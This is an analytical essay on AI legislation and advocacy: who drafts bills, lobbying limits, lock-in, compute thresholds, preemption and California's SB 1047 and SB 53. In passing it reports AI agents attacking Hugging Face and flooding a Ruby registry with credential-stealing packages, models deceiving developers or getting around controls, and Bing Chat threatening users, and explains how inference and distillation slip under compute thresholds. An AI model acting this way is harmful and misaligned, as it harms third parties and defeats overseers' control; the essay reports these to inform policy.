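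Knowing who wrote a bill helps a reader decide where to look for problems. A staffer with a company's draft should check what it says about penalties, exemptions and the regulator's powers, where the company has most to gain. Authorship doesn't show whether a clause is good. It matters most to an office without the time or knowledge to check the text, because that office has to rely on the author's honesty. The objection about authorship applies to safety advocates too. The Center for AI Policy published its own bill, but its edits to three offices' bills were as private as Anthropic's draft was before it leaked.

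The two sides also disagreed about how to read a draft bill. Cimino described the text as language for discussion that left out some things Anthropic wanted because its newest ideas weren't ready to become law. Mowshowitz answered that everyone in Washington reads a circulated bill as the author's request, so Congress learns from a weak one how little the author would accept. Experience seems to favour Mowshowitz. An office that receives a bill from a company known for its concern about safety could reasonably treat it as the most that anyone responsible would ask for.

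According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December that he hadn't read the legislative text his team had written. He said some offices had asked for language, and the team had gone beyond its task by turning the concepts into a complete document, with preemption wording that was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed and that he would take part in lobbying himself.

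The framework had caused no comparable dispute. Readers can fill in the details of a framework, as they can with the one-sentence statement on extinction, but a bill has to specify how the regulator would win in court. Briefers therefore have good reason to draft the text and show it to critics before any congressional office sees it. Anthropic got its most detailed criticism only after the leak, when people had already begun to treat the draft as what the company really wanted.

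### Who may propose a law?

Some briefers couldn't hand over a bill even if they thought it wise. Most American charities have 501(c)(3) tax status, which lets donors deduct their gifts but doesn't allow lobbying to be a substantial part of what the charities do. Many choose a more precise test that limits lobbying to 20% of the first $500,000 they spend and smaller shares of the rest. Under that test, a charity with the Center's budget of $1.6 million could spend about $230,000 a year on lobbying, or roughly a seventh of its budget.

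Under that test, a charity is lobbying when it gives a legislator its view of specific legislation, including a proposal that nobody has introduced yet. A model bill normally counts as lobbying, while an explanation of how AI might escape human control doesn't. Charities can still publish research that favours a policy, as long as they present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. They can also give technical advice when a committee asks for it in writing, but a staffer's spoken request for text at the end of a meeting doesn't qualify.

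The Center, by contrast, was a 501(c)(4), a type of group that can lobby without limit for its social purpose but whose donors get no tax deduction. It could campaign openly for its bill, and it endorsed two candidates for Congress, which a charity may never do. Its freedom to lobby made it harder to fund, because private foundations pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying and so usually prefer to support research and education. When its money was running out, the Center was trying to set up a partner charity. A donor had already promised to support the charity, but delays at the tax authority held up the gift.

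Federal civil servants work under tighter rules. They may answer a member's questions, and they often advise staff on whether a draft would work. But an agency that wants a new law normally must clear its proposal with the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which checks that it fits the president's programme. The law also forbids agencies from spending public money on campaigns to influence Congress. So an official convinced by a briefing that AI is dangerous can't simply take the briefer's bill to a friendly senator. This is another reason to ask officials for something that needs no new law, such as running a test or sharing a warning with another department.

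Government scientists who work for an agency are under the same rules. Many others work at contractor-run national laboratories. The government won't reimburse those contractors for lobbying, though it will generally pay for a factual presentation that Congress has requested. A scientist can show members what a model does and explain what a proposed test would miss, but would normally have to ask for a particular bill as a private citizen, without using the employer's time or name.

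These rules may partly explain why the field prefers raising awareness. A foundation can fund a hundred educational briefings much more easily than one campaign to pass a bill, regardless of which it thinks would do more good.

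## Can an early proposal lock in the wrong rule?

Tax law discourages charities from promoting bills, but some people who are free to promote them hold back because they fear lock-in, the persistence of an early rule or institution after the reasons for it have weakened. If they are right, a briefer who persuades a legislature to adopt a bad rule can do more harm than one who achieves nothing, because the rule will still be in force after people recognize its flaws.

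### Karnofsky's "sticky" governments

In early 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote that he was nervous about most of the ways governments might get involved in AI. He thought governments were "stickier" than companies, because they find it much harder to get rid of rules and processes that have stopped making sense. He preferred governments to keep their options open, because people still knew very little about the situations that would matter most.

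He also expected governments to treat AI mainly as a race against other countries, when he wanted them to consider that it might endanger everyone. And he thought even a very influential person would struggle to predict what a government would do with their advice.

Karnofsky suggested that governments hire people who understand the risks, find out how advanced AI is in other countries, pay for safety research and preserve their ability to monitor and regulate AI later. A briefer could turn most of these suggestions into specific requests. Karnofsky's argument is against commitments that are hard to undo, so it gives little support to briefing policymakers without requesting anything.

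Karnofsky's later work moved closer to rules. In a September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he proposed "if-then commitments". If a model has a particular dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if those protections aren't ready. Companies could make such commitments voluntarily, and governments could later enforce them. This is compatible with his earlier worry, since the burdensome duties begin only when a dangerous capability appears. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, which such rules would cover.

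His comparison with companies can also support early laws. A company can quickly drop an outdated safety policy, but it can drop a good one just as quickly when a competitor gets ahead. Supporters of AI laws want them partly because laws are harder to drop. That is a reason to take more care over a proposal. The case for waiting depends on how likely the proposal is to be wrong and how hard it would be to correct.

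### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a society can easily change its course but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

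Both sides of the argument about briefing can use this dilemma. People proposing a bill can say that AI will never again be so easy to steer, while those who prefer to explain the problem first can answer that a bill written now will probably regulate the wrong thing.

Collingridge expected forecasts to keep failing, so he wanted decision-makers to favour choices they could easily reverse after discovering a mistake, rather than wait. For a briefer, this makes the ease of correcting a rule as important as its content.

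### How a rule outlives its reasons

A legislature needs time and votes to correct a law, just as it did to pass it. In 1986 Congress let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, when few people stored messages for that long. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the change. A correction to an AI law would probably have to wait in a queue like the one Saxena found for the House floor.

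A rule can also gain defenders whose income depends on it. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the largest developers hire licensed private organisations to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. These assessors could not be sued over a disaster involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct. After a few years they would have staff, revenue and perhaps lobbyists, as well as good reason to oppose a switch to government testing. The SAFE AI Act, the draft House bill of December 2026, would put government testers inside the companies. Congress can consider that idea more easily now than it could once a private assessment industry existed.

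The July bill deals with part of this problem. An assessor would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether assessors were independent of the AI industry. These provisions could remove a bad assessor, but Congress would still have to act to replace private assessment.

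A rule can spread beyond the place that adopted it when other lawmakers copy it. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the broader bill from which the FRONTIER Act came. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, noticed that some of its transparency provisions came almost word for word from California's 2025 law on frontier AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that New York's and Illinois's laws are substantially the same on transparency. Copying spares companies from following several different rules, but it also repeats any mistake in the original. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion that critics attacked in Anthropic's draft bill are also in the FRONTIER Act.

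Politicians may also be unable to repeat a bargain. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state laws before he persuaded Trahan. She got a federal safety framework in return, but Roll Call (2026) reports that she also faced significant pushback. Many AI companies badly want relief from state laws, and safety advocates can offer it to them only once. If advocates trade it for a weak framework, they will have less to bargain with when they want a stronger one.

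### Counting operations

Compute thresholds are a good test of these worries, because governments adopted them early and chose exact numbers. For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the operations used in training, or training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often parts of words. Predicting the next token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

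Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Meta's model took almost four times that many, which is still well below the 10^26 threshold above which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government. With the same number of parameters, the model would have passed the EU threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the US threshold after about 41 trillion.

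None of this depends on price. If chips cost half as much to run, training the same model in the same way still takes 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so it stays on the same side of both lines, though more developers can then afford to cross them. A threshold in dollars does depend on price, since a model that costs $120 million to train this year might cost $60 million later and fall below a $100 million limit. Muehlhauser's $1 billion threshold describes a fixed quantity of computing, because it uses 2023 prices.

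In the FRONTIER Act, the 10^26 threshold determines which models count as frontier models, while revenue and spending determine how much their developers must do. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A newcomer that trained a dangerous model for $800 million would have only the lightest duties, even if its training run was well over the 10^26 threshold.

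### Why the numbers go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace continued for two years after Llama 3.1 came out, a developer could match the model with an eighth of the computation, about 4.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European line.

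Developers can also build on models that others have already trained. Fine-tuning, or giving a finished model extra training, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The small model keeps much of the large one's ability, though its own training may take far fewer operations than the threshold allows.

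Increased use of inference, the computation a model uses to answer questions after training, is the hardest change to capture with a training threshold. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and choose the best answer. Suppose Llama 3.1 tries one problem a thousand times and writes 10,000 tokens on each attempt. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the attempts take about 8 × 10^18 operations in total. That is less than a millionth of the training compute, yet the best of the thousand answers may be much better than the first.

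*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 operations in training may need only 10^24 if the developer makes up the difference through inference. That training run could fall a factor of ten below even the European threshold. The 2023 American order, the EU's Act and the emerging British approach do not mention inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference already took about four times as much computation as training, and predicts that its share will grow.

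This way around the line has limits. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that many of the techniques stop helping beyond some amount of computation. But some test results kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord suggests adding a lower line, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models that have had extra training to benefit from heavy inference. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this reasoning. It counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its 10^26 operations, but it doesn't count inference or set a lower line for models that rely on it.

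Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Defenders answer that officials have few other ways to tell which models deserve attention before anyone has tested them. Officials can count operations, and only a few companies make the chips needed for the biggest training runs. Ansari accepts thresholds as a first screen but not as a complete system of regulation. That seems right, because a badly chosen threshold does less damage if crossing it only triggers a closer look than if every important duty depends on it.

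An agency built around training runs might also find it hard to switch to monitoring inference. It can monitor training by asking cloud companies about a few large customers with long jobs, but inference involves huge numbers of short requests, many from software, and raises privacy issues for the people behind them. The agency would need different staff and legal powers, so a mistake about what to measure could last longer than a mistake about where to set the threshold.

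### What became of the early rules

If governments were as sticky as Karnofsky feared, the first AI rules should have proved hard to remove. Most of them didn't.

| Rule | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Extra duties for models above 10^25 operations | Applied from August 2025, with the same line still in force in September 2026 |
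| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI in areas such as hiring and credit, and in some regulated products | Postponed from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 | Risk management and protection against discrimination | Repealed and replaced in May 2026, before it took effect |

A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and Trump cancelled Biden's on his first day back in office. The postponement in Europe is more surprising because it required amending one of the best-known technology laws in the world. The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and The National Law Review reported that it came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the first of the original deadlines. Colorado's law was the first comprehensive state law on AI. According to *Free to Build*, a newsletter article from June 2026, its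 replacement has narrower duties, mostly concerning how organisations use AI.

The reporting duty in Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but its 10^26 threshold has become the usual American definition of a frontier model. The threshold was supposed to be temporary, until the Commerce Department could work out a better technical definition. California then wrote it into its 2025 law, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors used it again the following year.

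Under the sponsors' proposal, a new Commerce official would review the threshold at least every two years, taking gains in efficiency into account, but could only raise it. Raising it would help if large training runs became so common that harmless models crossed the threshold. But the official could not lower it to cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which gains in efficiency make more likely.

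Trump's revocation, the European postponement and Colorado's replacement also removed or delayed duties on AI developers or users. One exception is that the EU's amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images. But companies have money and a strong reason to get a burdensome rule changed, while few people organise to tighten a weak one. An early rule that is too strict will probably face an organised effort to loosen it. Safety-minded briefers should worry more than they usually do about a rule that is too weak, because it could last for years.

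Three years is a short time for judging lock-in, which may take decades to become obvious. Several of these rules also disappeared before companies or agencies had built much around them. The European threshold is the best one to watch because developers are now organising their compliance around it. The Commission can change it without a new Act, so if it is still 10^25 after it has clearly stopped identifying the riskiest models, Karnofsky's worry will look much stronger.

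### When a federal law stops the states

Preemption makes a mistake in a federal law harder to fix. States can't add a missing duty or try different approaches, so Congress can't copy the one that works best.

The June discussion draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development included setting the aims of training, changing the model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still have regulated what happened after a model's release. In return, the draft would have set its own rules on safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. It would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

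Bullock disagrees with readers who thought this would affect only the few state laws on catastrophic risk, because courts usually look at a law's effects as well as its stated subject. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law about chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

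Bullock was more concerned about laws that didn't exist yet. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and they might pass stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the danger becomes harder to deny. The draft would have blocked many of those laws, and Bullock feared that a good but inadequate framework from 2026 might then stay in place indefinitely. Bullock therefore judged the draft harmful overall, despite considering it the best federal framework anyone had yet proposed.

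Supporters of preemption want to avoid what Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called a "patchwork of fifty different state laws". Houchin, quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), thinks the patchwork would make it harder for American companies to compete with China while doing little for consumers. The federal government can also do things that states can't do well. Illinois requires audits, for example, but its law specifies little about who is qualified to do them, and the developer pays the auditor. A federal agency could license auditors and set detailed standards. Bullock accepts this and would give up state laws in exchange, but only on the subjects that the federal framework covers.

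The three-year limit would have reduced the risk of lock-in. Although legislative inertia usually protects an old rule, this ban on state laws would have expired if Congress did nothing. Companies would have lobbied for an extension, but it would have needed a majority in Congress.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, was narrower but had no end date. It overrode state rules on only three subjects (disclosing information about catastrophic risks, outside audits and reporting incidents) and left states free to protect children. But if its federal audits turned out to be useless, states would have to wait for Congress to fix them. A narrow ban on state rules that lasts twenty years could do more damage than a broad one that lasts three.

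The July bill would also make its emergency procedure, run by the Secretary of Commerce, the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders. But if the procedure proved too slow, the government would have no other legal way to act on those grounds until Congress changed the law.

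By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main federal bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. In six months the main proposal had gone from a broad, temporary ban on state laws to a narrow, permanent one, and then to no ban on stronger state laws. Sponsors can change their minds while a text is still a proposal. The risk of lock-in comes mostly from enacting a text, or from other legislatures copying it before anyone has found its flaws.

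### What delay locks in

Someone who waits for better knowledge may also lose the chance to use it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts 2023, when OpenAI supported licensing, with the US government's later hostility to regulation, when it tried to stop states from regulating frontier AI. A licensing bill might have been difficult to pass in 2023, but for a time it became close to impossible.

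Companies can use the delay to gain influence. In May 2026 the White House shelved an executive order that, according to *Free to Build*, would have included a 90-day review of new models before release. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against it. The order that Trump signed in June asked companies to share models voluntarily for up to 30 days. Transformer expects spending on AI campaigns in the 2028 election to far exceed spending in the 2026 midterms, though safety groups will spend too.

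Wider use of AI has a similar effect. If a hospital has built its scheduling around a particular model, its managers will object when an official wants to withdraw it. The more organisations depend on the model, the stronger the evidence of danger the official will need. A government can therefore reach the stage Collingridge described, when change is expensive, without passing any law.

Officials will also improvise when something alarms them. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. According to Bullock, this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The government was apparently caught by surprise, and it used powers meant for other purposes without giving the company a proper chance to respond. Bullock proposes building federal expertise early, because an agency can't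 learn to regulate a complex technology in a few months.

Improvised practices can become permanent too. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. If the Act passes, an emergency response may shape American AI law more than years of policy research have.

Events in the second half of 2026 also support waiting. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, Representative Scott Peters warned that "the window to get AI policy right is closing", according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But five months later Congress had stronger bills to consider. If it had passed the June draft right away, many states could not have regulated AI development until 2029, and members might have felt they had already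 dealt with the problem.

But the bills got stronger after a series of frightening incidents, which nobody could have planned on, and Congress still hadn't passed any of them. Briefers who wait are betting that the next incident will change minds without causing a catastrophe.

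## Which proposals remain useful when little is known?

Briefers can avoid betting on the next incident by asking for policies meant mainly to gather information. A staffer can act on such a request, and the briefer can make it without knowing how dangerous AI is or which safety standard is right. The usual proposals are reporting requirements (including for incidents), whistleblower protections, and funding for the government to test models itself.

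### What each ask would reveal

A rule that makes AI companies report their safety plans and test results shows which dangers each company looks for and what it promises to do about them. A legislature needs to know this before it sets a minimum standard. If, for example, four of the five largest developers already promise to hold back any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, writing that promise into law would require little new work from them, and a committee could concentrate on the fifth.

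Such a rule can require little work. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Winter and Bullock (2026) describe a federal rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finalized. It would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months. Winter and Bullock suggest that companies publish whatever reveals no secrets and send the rest to a federal agency in confidence, because state governments generally can't handle sensitive details securely.

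Incident reports show how and how often safeguards fail outside planned tests. That helps a government decide whether developers need stricter containment and whether officials need the power to shut a system down. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that these reports can alert a regulator to dangers it didn't know to ask about.

Employees may know about a worrying test result that their company left out of its reports. If whistleblowers keep revealing such omissions, officials have a reason to stop relying on companies' own reports and require outside audits. Whistleblower protection needs to cover dangers even when the company has broken no law. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a similar model without warning and stayed within the law. The AI Whistleblower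 Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would protect employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers even if no law was broken.

Government testers can check whether a model behaves as its developer reports. Without them, officials would struggle to tell when a model has gained a dangerous capability or to defend a decision to block a release. Testing capacity is probably the slowest of these proposals to carry out, since a government has to recruit scarce experts and set up secure facilities. According to Winter and Bullock, the UK's testing institute gets roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and they consider even the UK's funding far too little.

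### When demands for evidence get in the way

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for better evidence before passing AI laws, as opponents of AI bills often urge, can keep that evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose and have good reasons to disclose little. For example, Microsoft announced Bing Chat in February 2023, and the chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer might find the document.

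A record without accidents can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart during its 1986 launch, and those successes had made engineers more willing to ignore warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. When little is known, a government might ban the wrong thing, which can justify postponing a substantive rule. But it has reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they help it learn more. On the same grounds, Casper and colleagues defend using compute thresholds to trigger light duties such as registering a model.

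They list 15 goals for process rules, from registering models to documenting how to shut them down, and check which of these goals seven governments had adopted by February 2025. The EU had fully met nine and partly met five. The United States, Britain and Canada had each met only one, by setting up a government AI institute.

Companies may object that information gathered this way will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Legislators who have asked for evidence will find this reply hard to reject, though it won't reassure companies that expect the information to be damaging.

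A bigger difficulty is that a duty to report what they find can give companies a reason not to look. Casper and colleagues partly address this by proposing to let courts compare a company's documents with its competitors', so that an unusually thin risk assessment could count against the company. A briefer who asks for a reporting rule should therefore also ask who will read the reports and what happens if they are poor.

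### LawAI's case for "radical optionality"

Winter and Bullock want many of the same measures, but they worry more about regulating too early. They point to a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They think AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. They also think some government oversight of such a technology is inevitable. Since a competent agency takes years to build, they would start building it now and postpone most of the burdensome rules until the need for them is clear.

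The "radical" part is how much they would spend. They argue that governments should put almost unlimited money and effort into measures that preserve their options, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They would, however, watch closely for harm to innovation.

One objection is that an agency with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians must supervise it, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish its critics. That fear is reasonable, but without those powers a well-informed agency might see a disaster coming and have no legal power to stop it.

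The strategy also works only if some time passes between the first clear evidence and the catastrophe. It should appeal strongly to people who expect a slow build-up of smaller accidents, and much less to those who think the first unmistakable sign could be an AI system that nobody can stop. People in the second group may prefer to ask for limits now.

### One clause, written two ways

Some asks can't avoid imposing a real burden, and for those a drafter can limit lock-in through the wording. Here is an invented clause as a hurried drafter might write it:

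> A developer must have an independent organisation test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before releasing it.

The same duty could allow for mistakes:

> (a) A developer must have an independent organisation test any covered model before releasing it. (b) A covered model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency may raise or lower this number, or add other criteria. (c) The duty begins 60 days after the agency finds that any model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The agency must publish a finding every six months. If it misses a deadline, the duty begins at once. (d) Every two years the agency must report the test results to the legislature and recommend changes. (e) This section expires after six years unless the legislature renews it.

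Part (b) lets the agency correct the threshold without a new law, which matters because a fixed threshold can quickly become outdated. The 2024 California bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1, which was among the best reasoning models of its time. Winter and Bullock note that legislators probably added the dollar figure to reassure small companies, so a threshold the agency can change may face more political opposition. American courts have also become less willing to let agencies decide questions of great economic importance.

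Part (c) is an if-then rule like those Karnofsky proposed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that companies' own safety policies already follow this pattern. If the rule is a law, someone has to declare that a model has reached the stated capability. LawAI published a sample clause that would begin restricting exports of risky models once software could identify them cheaply, with error rates of no more than 1%. It admitted that nothing in the clause forced the Secretary of Commerce to determine that this condition had been met, so a hostile administration could delay the rule for years. The default in part (c) addresses this problem, but an agency could still publish a finding that no model has reached the capability. Without government testers, it would also have little basis for any finding.

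A mandatory review, as in part (d), brings a rule back to legislators, but they can ignore it. The expiry date in part (e) is harder to ignore but riskier, because opponents of a duty then only have to block its renewal. Safety-minded briefers should probably keep expiry dates for provisions that take options away, such as preemption, and use reviews for duties they want to last.

The second version is several times longer, and each addition gives lobbyists something else to weaken. A briefer with one page and ten minutes may do best to ask for the duty and the most important safeguard.

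### California's first attempt

California has tried both a demanding bill and a modest one. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the demanding one, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. Its outside sponsors were Encode Justice (now Encode), Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

Opponents said the danger was still hypothetical. Eight Californian members of Congress opposed the bill, and a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues argued that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Casper and colleagues quote his demand that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models,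 when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had recently co-written an article arguing that highly committal policies need strong evidence. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. It set out principles and did not argue for any particular bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that companies would manage their own risks and outsiders would gain ways to check on them.

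Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, under way. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains that he rewrote the bill around the experts' recommendations three weeks after the report appeared. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The report did not propose a bill, but it supplied most of the content of SB 53. This worked partly because a legislator with a bill was waiting for the report.

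| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Developer must write one and follow it | Developer must publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
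| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Oversight | A new board for frontier models | Existing state offices |

Late amendments weakened SB 53 further by narrowing which employees it protects, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new protection covers only those whose job involves assessing or managing catastrophic risk, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on older, more general laws.

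The verification half of the motto was also weakened. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their plans, and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough". But SB 53 does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025).

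### SB 53 in its first year

California's first AI safety law took effect in January 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the state said the breach didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Later disclosures about models from Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law.

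LawAI traces this to the definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require physical harm. For example, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if somebody dies or gets hurt. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence. A report can also be very short, and the state can't use the law to demand a follow-up. The duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach crossed that threshold.

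LawAI recommends replacing these judgments with events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It also recommends adding near misses and letting the state's emergency office create new categories by regulation.

Europe offers an example of how that flexibility can help. The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and read narrowly, that definition would exclude the Hugging Face breach. But the European Commission had issued guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and OpenAI reported this one to European regulators. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and OpenAI didn't report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords and other credentials.

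Californians learned of the best-known evidence of 2026 without SB 53. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach itself, and Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, notes that outside researchers could investigate only because the company let them in. The law may have produced useful evidence that the public can't see, since developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. LawAI warns that a company can keep those summaries thin by assessing its models less carefully. Any duty to report findings can create this incentive.

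The law's failure had quick political results. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom signed two laws on the outside organisations that check AI systems. He then told officials to study four changes: putting independent verifiers inside the labs, having them check companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the definition of an incident (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

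The resulting recommendations, published in November, went further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set safety standards for all AI companies, order shutdowns in an emergency and be able to cap the use of AI to design its successors. None of this is law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The state is also building capacity slowly. Even on the governor's accelerated schedule, it has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving verifiers.

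### Do partial measures help or reassure?

ControlAI says it doesn't support policies that fail to deal with the extinction risk from superintelligence, such as deregulation or moratoriums on data centres. The same reasoning counts against reporting rules, because a company could file every report on time and still build superintelligence. Legislators who have passed an "AI safety law" can also tell voters, and themselves, that they have handled the problem. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that it could create a false sense of security, but his warning arguably applies more to SB 53, which he later signed. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 makes companies disclose what they intend to do without verifying that they do it.

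ControlAI accepts some small steps. Its *For Strategic Partners* lists "incremental steps" towards a world safe from superintelligence, beginning with officials acknowledging the risk in public. The group seems to judge a step by whether it leads towards a ban. A reporting rule may therefore qualify, since a government can't enforce a ban without knowing who is training which models. The amendment that ControlAI helped draft in Britain included a report every six months.

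Supporters of modest laws argue that these laws make stronger ones possible. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 a "critical first step" that should inform later policy. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock advised people who want much stricter rules to support modest ones in the meantime, arguing that sweeping measures had no realistic chance of passing soon. Politicians in London and Washington have since proposed bans on superintelligence, but neither ban has become law.

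The year's events in California fit the supporters' account, since a modest law came first and stronger proposals followed. But frightening incidents came in between, and they might have led to the same proposals even without the law. SB 53 probably did make the response easier, because officials had a definition to amend and an office already receiving reports, and critics could identify the exact wording that was inadequate.

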